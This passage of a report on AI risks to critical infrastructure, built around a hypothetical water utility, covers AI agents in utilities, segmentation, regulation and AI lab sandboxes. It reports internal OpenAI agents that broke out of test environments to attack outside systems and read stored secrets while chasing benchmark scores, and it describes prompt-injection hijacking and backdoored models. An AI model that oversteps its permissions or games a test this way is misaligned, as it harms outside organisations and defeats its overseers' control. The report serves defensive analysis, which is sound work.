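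Both incidents involved internal agents running without the safeguards of OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests after the July incident, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems during the benchmark by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for operators who use the product as sold, but these safeguards offer no protection against someone who has stolen the model or runs a different one without safeguards.

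### Attacks directed by people

People have also used AI agents against operators of essential services. On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed cases. NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) states that the attacks affected various organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, in at least two sectors. In every case the agency knew of at that point, the attackers had compromised the victim's IT systems.

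Two days later the NCSC's director, Florian Schütz, gave more detail. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры. Швейцария впервые официально признала успешные взломы*, reports five incidents, four of them successful. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. There was no serious disruption and no sign that the intruders had compromised industrial control systems. The authorities have named neither the victims nor the attackers.

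Neither account describes an intruder using one victim to reach the next, so the attackers probably searched many organisations for familiar weaknesses and entered them separately. Antipov writes that the main danger is that AI speeds up known types of attack by finding unpatched systems and weak passwords in far less time. The NCSC's advice includes installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, exposing fewer systems and using stronger sign-in methods.

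A 24-hour target is demanding for a utility with one IT employee. It applies only to internet-facing systems, so the easiest way to meet it is to have very few such systems.

A case in Mexico came closer to physical equipment. According to Antipov, the security company Dragos described in spring 2026 an attempt by criminals to get into the industrial systems of Monterrey's water utility using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. People rather than the AI chose the target, and the account does not describe them gaining control of pumps or valves. The case shows that attackers with AI tools are interested in industrial systems and do not need the newest models to try to get into them, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025.

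### No known case of physical control

No public account describes an AI that, acting on its own, used access of this kind to take control of physical equipment. At OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents controlled servers and cloud accounts. In Australia, one agent read files on a statistics server. The Swiss intruders were people using AI tools, and the authorities have seen no sign that they reached industrial controls. Intruders did take over PLCs in the American water attacks of July 2026, but there was no evidence that they had used AI, as CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026) noted in August.

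This is only partly reassuring, because the July agents had no reason to enter a plant. They were pursuing better test scores, and Hugging Face does not run one. They never approached the barrier between an office network and a plant, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have stopped them. The record is also incomplete. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only by searching its own old logs. If an agent caused a brief fault in a pump, the victim might be left with only a puzzling maintenance report, as nearly happened at the Polish heat plant.

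There are better reasons to think the remaining step is a real obstacle. Each transfer in July depended on something the next system would accept, such as an exposed credential or an uploaded file. Neither works on a PLC that no outside network can reach, and a plant with its own accounts rejects credentials from the office or the cloud.

On the other hand, human intruders or AI agents have already completed every part of the route separately. Human intruders have gone from office networks to industrial controls in Ukraine, and from one energy site to another in Poland. AI agents have crossed between organisations in the real world and have moved industrial equipment in a laboratory.

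An AI that combined these steps would probably use a credential that someone had left in the wrong place. The 956 secrets at OpenAI were in a service built to keep them safe, and agents read them within hours of the first alert. Alder Falls has far fewer secrets, so its staff could go through them in a day or two. They should check the office systems, cloud storage and the PLC contractor for any password or key that also gives access to something in the plant. An intruder could use any of these to get in, and staff can prevent that by changing each one and storing the replacement somewhere else.

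## AI tools inside infrastructure operators

Unlike the agents that entered Hugging Face, the scheduling agent at Alder Falls did not have to find a way in, because the utility gave it an account. Operators of essential services are adding AI tools to their own systems, and each tool is a new coupling. How much control a tool could pass on depends mostly on what the operator lets it do.

### Advice, accounts and control

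Some tools only give advice. A model may analyse a pump's vibration and warn that a bearing is wearing out, or summarise a manual for an engineer, and a person decides what to do. Agents with accounts in business systems can act on their own, for example by sending email or booking a repair. A smaller group of tools can control physical processes directly, for example by changing the speed of a pump.

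*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published in December 2025 with agencies from five other countries, sorts uses of AI by distance from the equipment. Close to the equipment, most AI is predictive, meaning engineers have trained it on measurements to estimate something specific, such as when a generator will need repair. Some modern PLCs run small models of this kind. Language models and agents mostly work in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

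A predictive model takes in numbers and returns an estimate. False readings can make the estimate wrong, but the model can't sign in to another system. An agent can, because it holds credentials, and an attacker could direct it through prompt injection. At a water utility, the AI that could most easily spread access is therefore usually an agent used in the office rather than a predictive model used at the pumps.

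This may change, because the agencies expect more industrial devices to include AI that can help modify controls. Some products with built-in AI may already need internet access, so a utility could add an internet connection to its plant just by replacing old equipment.

In a hospital or a bank, the business systems are the essential service. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, describes agents that route patients and approve loans. In early 2026 Amazon extended a health agent to more than 200 million Prime members. It interprets lab results and supports prescriptions, without a clinician in every routine exchange. An agent like this could do serious harm without any access to OT.

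### What the adoption figures count

In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language, which 11.8% of businesses did.

Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* points out that the survey counts any use of AI. A company where one clerk uses a chatbot to translate letters counts the same as one that lets a model run its production line. The 20% figure also covers businesses in general. Large power companies may well use AI more than the average firm, but the share that lets AI control equipment is probably far lower.

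Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but the claim is plausible. Staff also use unapproved AI tools, for example to troubleshoot a fault, and these won't appear on an official list. To judge its exposure, a utility needs to know how many AI agents have accounts, which systems each can access, and whether any can change a physical process.

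### Many operators, one model

Thapa and colleagues warn that if several operators share a model, a single compromise at its source can reach all of them at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar argument about attacks on the AI industry, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). However, controlling a popular model does not necessarily mean controlling everyone who uses it.

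When a utility uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, software on the utility's server sends the model its instructions, a list of repairs and any relevant email. The model runs on the provider's computers and sends back text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as one that creates a work order. The utility's software then determines whether to carry out the request, which it would do with the utility's own credential. A fixed rule or a person can block any request at that point.

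Other utilities' requests to the same model run separately. The model does not normally change between updates, so it doesn't carry one customer's instructions over to another. But some providers also run the agent's software and store its credentials, and a break-in at one of these providers would resemble the theft of Drift's tokens.

Four different events can affect a shared model:

| Event | Who is affected | What it can cause |
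|---|---|---|
| The provider has an outage | Every operator that calls the model | Disruption only |
| The provider releases a faulty update | Every operator on the new version | Disruption, including wrong actions by agents |
| Someone sends hostile input to one deployment | One operator | Access to whatever that agent can open |
| The model misbehaves everywhere | Potentially every operator that uses it | Access, within each agent's permissions |

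**Outages.** American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* warns that data centre interruptions could disrupt vital national functions that rely on AI. An outage harms an operator less if its staff can still do the work themselves, but CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

**Faulty updates** can be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike fault, because nothing crashes. If a new version of the model starts reading 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April, every maintenance schedule will still look normal, but some repairs will be booked for the wrong month. This can happen without anyone gaining control of a system. An operator can reduce this risk by staying on the old version until it has tested the new one, if the provider allows that.

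**Hostile input.** An attacker who hijacks the agent at Alder Falls with an email could send the same email to forty-one towns. It might work in all of them because of a shared weakness, since their agents would tend to make the same mistake. The hijack itself does not travel through the model from one town to the next.

Thapa and colleagues describe backdoors that an attacker plants in a model's training data. The model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the problem. A model might also have a harmful tendency that nobody planted. In either case, the model could misbehave at every utility that uses it, but the separate copies could not easily coordinate without something like the shared server that OpenAI's agents used.

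An intruder who controlled the provider's servers would be in a stronger position, because they could alter the model's answers before they reached customers and choose which customers to target and when. Access would then spread from the provider to its customers, much as it did in the Kaseya attack.

An intruder at the model's provider would still be limited to the permissions each customer had granted. Suppose 1,000 utilities use the same model. At 900 it only drafts and summarises, at 90 it runs agents with office accounts, and at 10 it can also change pump settings. An outage would affect all 1,000, and the model is a single point of failure for any that can't work without it. An intruder could give bad advice to all 1,000, but could act directly in the office systems of only 100 and on the pumps of only 10.

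An AI tool can do damage just by giving bad advice. In a hypothetical case from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker tampers with a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure follows it. The attacker has then caused the switching without holding any credentials. An automatic limit that blocks unsafe switching would help because it applies no matter who suggested the action.

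### Agents that join separate systems

An agent can also connect systems that a utility has kept apart. In a hypothetical example from the May 2026 guidance on agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one low-risk tool whose output the agent uses can then use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more powerful system to act for them.

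The same thing could happen gradually at Alder Falls. Suppose the scheduling agent starts with access only to the work-order folder. Staff then let it read email, so that the PLC contractor can suggest dates. Later, to save a phone call, they let it switch on the contractor's remote connection to the plant before each visit. A stranger's email might now cause the agent to switch on that connection. The stranger would still need the contractor's password to use it, but the utility can no longer rely on the connection being off between visits, even though the firewall works as before.

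The number of possible routes between systems grows faster than the number of accounts. An AI agent with accounts in n systems connects n(n − 1)/2 pairs of systems, so three accounts connect 3 pairs and eight accounts connect 28. Many of these connections will be harmless, but a manager who approves the eighth account is unlikely to check all seven connections it adds.

Agents that trust each other's messages can also spread access between organisations. If the contractor used an agent to send maintenance instructions to agents at all forty-one utilities, someone who hijacked the contractor's agent could try to steer the utilities' agents. The guidance describes this kind of trust as a risk but gives no real case. The Drift thefts are the closest example, although those intruders stole an AI product's tokens and did not steer the AI itself.

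The most dependable limits are enforced outside the model, where a persuasive email can't change them. The agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They also advise giving agents temporary credentials for high-impact actions and blocking agents from changing their own privileges or editing the logs.

Tsipursky (2026) argues in *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys* that network operators should cap what an agent can do without a person's approval. For the agent at Alder Falls, the cap might be ten work orders a day, with no purchases and no control over remote connections. A sensible cap also keeps the number of approvals low, because someone who has to approve two hundred requests a day will soon stop reading them.

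### Automated decisions that react to one another

AI systems can affect each other without sharing a model or an account. For example, software at many water utilities might move pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap, while the power company's software sets prices according to demand. When the utilities shift their pumping, they change demand, which then affects the next price.

Demand rises 100 MW above target, so the price goes up and the utilities cut their pumping. If they cut too much, demand ends up below target, the price falls and they all start pumping again. Let g be the size of each new error compared with the last:

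- If g is 0.5, the errors are 100, −50, 25 and −12.5 MW, and the swings die out.
- If g is 1.2, the errors are 100, −120, 144 and −173 MW, and the swings grow.

If each utility adds 0.025 to g, twenty utilities give 0.5, which is stable, but forty-eight give 1.2. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a successful trial at one utility is weak evidence of what will happen when fifty buy the same product.

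Thapa and colleagues describe a similar danger in protective systems, where several automated defences may reinforce a disturbance instead of damping it. This can happen without AI, as it did when generators in Spain disconnected one after another. AI could make such reactions more common by automating more decisions, especially if many operators use the same model and so respond in the same way.

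Only data passes between the utilities and the power company in this example. An intruder who controlled one utility's software could therefore cause disruption by manipulating the price, but could not use that control to sign in to another utility.

Fixed limits are usually the best way to stop these swings. Each PLC could restrict how often a pump starts and keep the tank from falling below a set level. The utilities could also add random delays so that they don't all respond at once. If prices change hourly, an operator has time to notice the problem and return to a fixed timetable, but if the systems react within seconds, the limits have to work automatically.

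### The CSIRO review

Much of this is reasoning about what could happen. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, checked how much published evidence there is. They searched research databases and government and industry reports, mainly from 2015 onwards. They screened 250 records and kept 226, dropping the rest for reasons such as no connection to AI or too little detail.

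Thapa and colleagues then compared each source with fifty questions, ten for each of five types of risk. A source could count towards more than one type, so the five totals add up to 320, more than the number of sources kept. The 23 sources on spread between systems make up about a tenth of those kept. Thapa and colleagues write that empirical evidence on such spread "remains sparse", partly because these events are hard to observe and confirm. They describe the new AI couplings as plausible, and caution that their counts show how much people have published on each risk, not how often it occurs.

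Even the count of 23 probably overstates the evidence on the spread of access. The review's definition of a cascade includes failures, compromises and bad decisions, so a paper about an AI forecast that causes a blackout would count. But the search looked for sources that mention both AI and infrastructure, so it would probably have missed an attack like the one on the smaller Polish heat plant, which had no known link to AI. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers have documented little spread through AI systems, but it can't show that such spread is unlikely.

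### Government guidance and the objections to it

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions." They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure they can return to ordinary automation or manual control. If a model needs plant data, the plant should send it out, so that the AI has no permanent route in. Operators should also be able to switch off AI features in the products they buy.

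The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners covers agents more generally. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, that would rule out many of the uses Ewbank describes in hospitals and banks. In July the ASD also called for ways to halt an agent and reverse its actions. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list could not undo the change. The same limitation could be serious if an agent had changed a water treatment setting.

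A utility with one IT employee can't run the continuous monitoring, regular attack exercises and several independent monitoring systems that the May guidance recommends. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises organisations to expect growing compliance demands and keep records of how they reduce risk, which also takes staff time.

The agencies partly address this by asking operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job, and by suggesting that they drop some low-value tasks altogether. Refusing an agent a permission also takes much less work than monitoring how it uses one. Pendleton and colleagues believe the boom in AI investment is strong enough to support the extra work of making AI resilient. That is more convincing for AI companies than for small utilities, which would benefit most if suppliers built these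 protections into their products.

The other main objection is that limits make AI less useful. An agent that has to stop and ask saves less time, and the delay could matter during an attack. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, argues that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its 18 recommendations include measures to support AI-based defence in OT.

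Many useful tools need no control over equipment. In a fictional example in the December guidance, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The model only has to read data, and a month is plenty of time for a person to approve a repair.

Defending against a fast intruder is a harder case. A reasonable compromise is to let software take a few simple, reversible steps on its own, such as cutting a contractor's connection, but to leave the decision to stop or reprogram a pump to a person.

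The guidance is voluntary. Ewbank wants the US government to set mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure, including protection against prompt injection, a way for people to override important decisions, and a log of everything an agent does on its own. Agencies for each sector would add their own standards, since a hospital and a power company need different rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure, which SC Media reports would unlock federal resources for its security. That could make a break-in at an AI provider less likely, but it would not reduce the permissions utilities give their agents.

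Pendleton and colleagues spent a year studying AI in critical infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They generally recommend that governments, businesses and other organisations apply the practices operators already use when they bring new technology into critical systems, before AI becomes too embedded to change easily. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. A workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a similar lesson from remote monitoring.

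The water attacks of July 2026 support the comparison, since many of the intruders came in through modems installed for convenience. The argument about timing also applies to Alder Falls. If the utility withdraws a permission from its scheduling agent today, a clerk can draw up the maintenance schedule by hand, but in ten years there may be nobody left who knows how to do it.

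## Segmentation designs and how well they hold

Withdrawing a permission from Alder Falls's scheduling agent restricts that agent but not an intruder elsewhere on the office network. Segmentation limits what anyone on a network can reach, whichever account they use. Engineers can choose from four main designs, and many plants combine several.

### The Purdue model

In the early 1990s, researchers at Purdue University sorted a factory's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. Their aim was to organise the computing, and security engineers adopted the scheme later. At Alder Falls the levels would be:

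- Level 0: pumps, valves and sensors
- Level 1: the PLCs that run them
- Level 2: the control-room screens
- Level 3: systems that serve the whole plant, such as the historian, a database of past readings
- Levels 4 and 5: the office network and its links to the outside world

Traffic may pass only between neighbouring levels. Many plants also put a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4. The historian sends a copy of its readings to a server in the DMZ, and the billing clerk reads it there. The clerk's computer never connects to the plant, and a firewall blocks any attempt to reach a PLC from the office.

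This design can't stop an intruder who has a valid credential for each level and moves through them one at a time. It also fails if equipment skips levels, as at the distant pumping station, where a mobile modem connects a level 1 PLC directly to the outside world. And because the model does not restrict traffic within a level, someone who controls one PLC may be able to reach all the others.

### Zones, conduits and smaller segments

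IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. Controlled paths called conduits connect the zones. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends this model for drawing clear boundaries.

Alder Falls could make the distant pumping station one zone and chlorine dosing another, although both have PLCs at level 1. The conduit to the pumping station would carry tank readings one way and pump commands the other, and block everything else. A similar rule on the private mobile network in Poland would have let the wind farm and the heat plant contact the distribution company but not each other.

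A conduit that has to carry commands will also carry harmful ones from an intruder in the control room. Conduits can also form chains. Suppose the office is allowed to send files to a server in the DMZ, and that server is allowed to send files to the control room. No rule connects the office directly to the control room, but an intruder who takes over the server can get from the office to the control room. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to follow every chain to its end.

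Microsegmentation applies the same idea to single devices. In the British NCSC's example, a sensor may contact its own controller and nothing else in the zone. This greatly limits an intruder, but an engineer has to write rules that allow every connection the plant needs. Thirty devices have 30 × 29 = 870 possible one-way connections, of which a plant might need forty. If the engineer leaves out one that operators use once a year, nobody may notice until they need it.

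CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) is a guide for US federal agencies that any organisation can use. It recommends working on one group of systems at a time, in four steps:

1. Choose the systems to separate.
2. List everything they depend on.
3. Write the rules.
4. Test the rules, then enforce them.

During testing, the network can report forbidden traffic without blocking it, which helps to find connections used only once a year. CISA acknowledges that small segments are harder to maintain than large ones, but large ones let an intruder reach more systems. It also notes that old industrial devices often can't run segmentation software, so the network equipment around them has to enforce the rules.

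### One-way gateways

A data diode is a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Some have a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other. At Alder Falls, a diode could carry readings from the historian to the office.

The diode would block all return traffic, including commands, stolen passwords and requests from a hijacked scheduling agent. Unlike a firewall, which a careless engineer can open by changing a setting, a diode has no setting that reverses it. This makes it the strongest of the four barriers against an AI that keeps searching for mistakes.

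A diode protects only the route it sits on. It doesn't block attacks through the modem at the pumping station or from an infected memory stick that a contractor carries into the control room. It also prevents remote repairs over that route. If the utility keeps a separate two-way connection for the PLC contractor, an intruder can use that connection instead.

Some plants install a diode facing inwards, for example to import files. Data can then flow only into the plant, but the files may still be harmful to the software that opens them, as the datasets uploaded to Hugging Face were. Two diodes installed in opposite directions form a two-way connection, and the NCSC advises against using this arrangement and relying on software inside the plant to make the traffic safe.

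### Zero trust

In a traditional network, a computer often gets access because it is inside the perimeter. Under zero trust, a checkpoint examines every request, wherever it comes from. When an engineer at Alder Falls asks to change a pump setting, the checkpoint verifies the engineer's identity, identifies their computer, and checks whether it is up to date and what change they are requesting. It can withdraw access during the session if something changes.

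The checkpoint blocks a login with a stolen password from an unfamiliar computer, and it blocks an infected office PC that tries to contact machines it has no reason to use. It may not block an intruder who controls the engineer's own computer and makes only changes that the engineer is allowed to make. The checkpoint is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it can approve any request.

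Many PLCs carry out any correctly formed command and have no way to check who sent it. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, rejects the wholesale use of office security methods in plants. It recommends a jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ that every remote user must pass through. The jump host can require a second proof of identity before the user reaches a PLC.

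Checks can also fail during an emergency. If the sign-in service is down while a tank is overflowing, operators still need to reach the controls, so CISA wants every plant to have emergency accounts that are short-lived and strictly audited. It also generally prefers signing commands to encrypting them, because equipment can still read a signed command after a certificate expires and need not stop working.

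### Binding rules for the grid

NERC writes detailed rules on separation for North America's high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. The rules require each company to draw an electronic security perimeter around its more important control systems.

*CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025), a presentation from the Texas grid reliability body, summarises the current rules on remote access. Remote users must connect through an intermediate system, using encryption and more than one proof of identity. Companies must also be able to see which suppliers are connected and disconnect them.

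Under NERC's *CIP-005-8*, a company must block all traffic through its network perimeter except what is necessary, and must record the reason for allowing that traffic. Time-sensitive messages between protective devices are exempt. NERC's *CIP-005-8 Technical Rationale* (2024) explains that the revision also allows zero trust and other designs that do not depend on a network perimeter. The revised rules take effect on 1 July 2028, and companies may adopt them earlier, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026).

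A perimeter does little about someone it has already admitted. In FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the commission describes a gap in the older rules, which treated suppliers and staff with authorised access as trustworthy. It approved a requirement to watch traffic inside the perimeter, and told NERC to extend this to the systems that control entry to networks and buildings. FERC approved the extended version in August 2026, as the American Public Power Association reported. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the timetable:

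| From | Where internal monitoring becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| October 2028 | Control centres and their backups |
| October 2029 | Systems that control entry to those centres' networks and buildings |
| October 2030 | Other medium-impact sites with outside connections, such as some substations and power stations |
| October 2031 | Systems that control entry at those sites |

The earliest deadline comes more than five years after FERC first ordered the monitoring in January 2023. AISI's tests suggest that AI models' ability to attack networks can change considerably within months. A company that waits for the deadline will be defending against much more capable models than the rule was designed for.

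The rules are weaker for sites whose individual loss would hardly affect the grid. FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for these sites in March. In its earlier proposal, FERC estimated that the change would affect 1,673 organisations, 406 of them small. Each small organisation would spend about $19,000 once, plus $14,938 on paperwork over three years. This seems a reasonable price, since the attack on about 30 Polish wind and solar farms showed that intruders can hit many small sites on the same day.

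Federal law also excludes local distribution from its definition of the bulk power system. The companies that lost control of their breakers in Ukraine in 2015 were distribution companies, so similar American networks could fall largely outside these rules.

### Sectors with weaker rules or none

Alder Falls buys power from a grid whose control centre must have a perimeter, but no federal rule requires one for its own pumps. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. A 2018 law still requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to electronic systems, but not to separate their networks.

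Other American sectors vary:

- **Pipelines.** After the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline companies to separate IT from OT well enough for each to keep working if intruders compromise the other. It later issued similar orders to railways.
- **Telecoms.** In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers have a legal duty to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling in November, so the duty lasted less than a year.

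The European Union's NIS2 directive requires operators in energy, water, health and telecoms to manage their cyber risks, but it does not prescribe a network design.

The British guidance on connecting OT, which agencies in six other countries helped to write, describes goals and sets no minimum requirements. The NCSC asks operators to record why they need each connection and which senior person is responsible for its risk. All connections should start from inside the plant, so that nothing on its boundary accepts connections from outside. Between zones, operators should at least restrict traffic to a fixed list of what is permitted.

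A written reason for each connection may be the most useful of these for a small utility, because it costs almost nothing. If nobody at Alder Falls can explain what a connection is for, the manager has a good argument for switching it off.

### What surveys and security tests find

In a 2025 SANS Institute survey of about 330 people who work in industrial security, 22% reported an incident in the past year, and around half of those incidents began with unauthorised access from outside. Only 13% of respondents had fully adopted advanced controls on remote access, such as recording each session.

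The survey's finding about outside access is based on few cases. If every respondent answered, 22% is about 73 people, and half of that is about 36. SANS sells security training, and security companies sponsor its surveys. People who answer them probably care more about security than most, so security at small utilities may well be worse than the survey results indicate.

Dragos, which sells assessments and monitoring, found poor separation between networks in 77% of its customer assessments in 2021, 50% in 2022 and 28% in 2023. The decline may overstate progress, because the customers differ from year to year and returning customers may have fixed what Dragos found the first time. In 2022, 54% of the customers assessed did not keep separate user accounts for IT and OT, up from 44% in 2021.

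More recently, Dragos reported that only 46% of the environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring, but it did not give the sample size. The figure does not measure segmentation, but a plant without monitoring may not find out that its segmentation has failed.

Tests by hired intruders are better evidence than surveys because someone actually tries the barriers. CISA runs such tests, called red-team assessments, for organisations that ask, and has published the results of several without naming the organisations:

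| Test | How far the testers got | What stopped or slowed them |
|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, 2022 | Across several distant sites, to computers next to sensitive business systems | A second sign-in check protected one system, and time ran out before they reached another |
| US federal agency, 2023 | Control of the agency's main network, then a computer at a partner organisation | An account they obtained at another partner had too few permissions to be useful |
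| Infrastructure operator, published in 2024 | Through the DMZ to full control of the main office network and several sensitive systems | A technical control blocked their first attempt, by email |

In the 2024 case, the testers got in through a tool that a different company had left behind after an earlier security test the organisation had paid for.

The federal case is the most relevant to spread between organisations. The agency's sign-in system trusted a partner's system, which trusted a second partner's. The testers followed this chain to the second partner, where a weakly protected administrator account gave them control of a computer. CISA noted that ordinary audits rarely examine such chains, partly because no single organisation owns the whole chain.

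These results come from a few organisations that volunteered, and the testers aimed mainly at business systems. The results are therefore better evidence about office networks than about the barrier protecting a plant. When the testers failed, it was usually because of an extra check or a lack of permissions, which would hinder an AI too. They ran out of time before reaching the remaining system, and an AI that worked faster or kept going longer might have got there.

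In 2025 CISA and the US Coast Guard described a search for intruders at an infrastructure operator. They found none, but they discovered that ordinary office accounts could reach the industrial control (OT) network directly and that many computers shared the same administrator password. The operator's IT and OT networks were nominally separate, but anyone who stole an office worker's password could have started exploring the control network.

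### How exceptions build up

Exceptions to segmentation usually solve a real problem. Without remote access, the PLC contractor at Alder Falls would have to travel for a day to make a five-minute correction, and the town would pay for that day. But in the British NCSC's example of a badly segmented plant, a contractor who connects to service one machine can reach every other device on the network.

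The NCSC recommends one well-protected gateway for all suppliers, with each connection switched on only when needed. The utility can insist on this only if its contract allows it, and a town that is one of forty-one customers has little bargaining power. The forty-one customers could make the request together, which would also be cheaper for the contractor than meeting different demands from each.

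Control-room staff often share one administrator account for the whole shift so that nobody has to type a password while an alarm is sounding. CISA accepts shared accounts on older equipment if the operator adds other safeguards, such as physical controls and changing the password when someone leaves. A shared account is dangerous when it also works from the office or over the internet. Alder Falls could keep its shared account but make it work only at the control-room desk, behind a locked door.

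CISA also advises against any direct trust between the sign-in systems for IT and OT. Keeping them separate means staff have two passwords to remember and the town has two systems to maintain, so a manager with one IT employee will be tempted to connect the systems.

Forgotten connections are the hardest to remove because someone has to find them first. CISA cautions that an ordinary network scan, the usual way an IT department would look for them, can knock an old industrial device offline. The alternatives are to monitor traffic passively, which misses a modem that isn't transmitting at the time, or to visit every site and trace the cables. For a utility with a dozen sites, visiting them is probably the better choice.

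Old equipment creates exceptions that last for decades. The NCSC recommends treating any product that no longer gets security updates as untrusted, and regards separating it from the network as a temporary measure until the operator replaces it. A small town may have to wait for its next bond issue to pay for the replacement. Replacing the firewall is easier than replacing the PLCs and need not stop the pumps, so a limited budget achieves more when spent on the network boundary.

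That boundary can become a shared weakness when companies rely on the same make of firewall to keep intruders out. In May 2023, intruders attacked 22 Danish energy companies through flaws in one make of firewall, according to SektorCERT, the security centre for Denmark's critical sectors. Several of the companies responded by disconnecting from the internet.

### Disconnecting and working by hand

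A plant that can disconnect and run on its own still has a barrier when the others fail. The Danish companies called running this way "island mode". At one of them, staff could no longer monitor remote sites and had to drive out to operate them.

The British NCSC describes three ways to disconnect. A plant with poor internal separation can only cut all its connections at once. A better-divided plant can cut a single service, such as the connection of a supplier that has reported a break-in, and keep the rest. A plant with a data diode can cut all other connections but keep sending readings out, so that managers and regulators still know what is happening. Good segmentation therefore makes disconnection less disruptive, and staff are more likely to use it early.

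CISA warns that disconnecting systems suddenly may interrupt critical processes or even cause a safety incident. It wants operators to decide in advance when to disconnect and who may give the order. A break-in on the network that runs safety equipment might justify stopping the plant, but one on an engineer's computer that is already disconnected from the network probably would not.

Alder Falls would need to find out whether anything in the plant depends on an outside service, such as a clock signal, an online licence check or a chemical supplier's ordering system. It would also need a contractor who agrees to come in person, backups of the PLC programs, and its own licensed copy of the software that loads them, since the backups would be of little use if the only licensed copy were on the contractor's server.

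Manual operation requires more:

- hand switches that work without the PLC
- gauges that staff can read on site
- written instructions for each pump and for dosing chlorine
- enough people who have done it before

The last item is expensive. Suppose manual operation requires one person around the clock at each of three sites. That takes 504 staff hours a week, or about thirteen full-time staff, and costs about $20,000 a week at $40 an hour. Practising for four hours at each site twice a year takes 24 staff hours, or about $1,000. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a small town could easily afford the practice but not manual operation for long.

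The cost is much higher for a large company. In March 2019, ransomware forced the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro to run many of its plants by hand. Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million kroner (more than $60 million) in the first half of that year, mostly in lost production.

There seem to be no public figures on how often utilities practise running their plants by hand. CISA recommends reviewing response plans every quarter and testing them at least once a year. GridEx, the large exercise NERC holds every two years, simulates attacks to test decisions and communication, so a company can take part without checking that its manual controls still work.

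Manual operation also does not suit every sector. People can open a valve or close a breaker by hand, but they can't route mobile calls or process card payments that way at anywhere near the normal rate. This last barrier works best in sectors such as water, where water stored in tanks gives staff time to reach the pumps.

### The networks where AI is developed and run

The designs that protect a plant can also contain an AI, but they need to block traffic in the opposite direction. A waterworks mainly needs to stop commands coming in, so its diode should only let data out. A laboratory testing a risky model needs to stop the model's actions getting out, so its diode should let in software and test material and let nothing out.

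OpenAI's test network had no such barrier in July 2026. A chain of conduits ran from the sandboxes through the package server to the internet, similar to the chain through the DMZ server at Alder Falls.

OpenAI's first response was close to the NCSC's full isolation. On 20 July it blocked all outgoing traffic from the affected research environment and cut off access to the package server, which it later removed from that environment altogether. In its technical report, OpenAI then describes a new design:

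- Research systems may contact only a short list of approved destinations.
- High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another system. It may use only a service that supplies saved copies of web content, and only where a task needs it.
- Risky code runs inside separate virtual machines. The sandbox and the wider computer cluster each have their own network limits, so a failure of one leaves the other in place.
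- Programs can't change the limits on their own network access.
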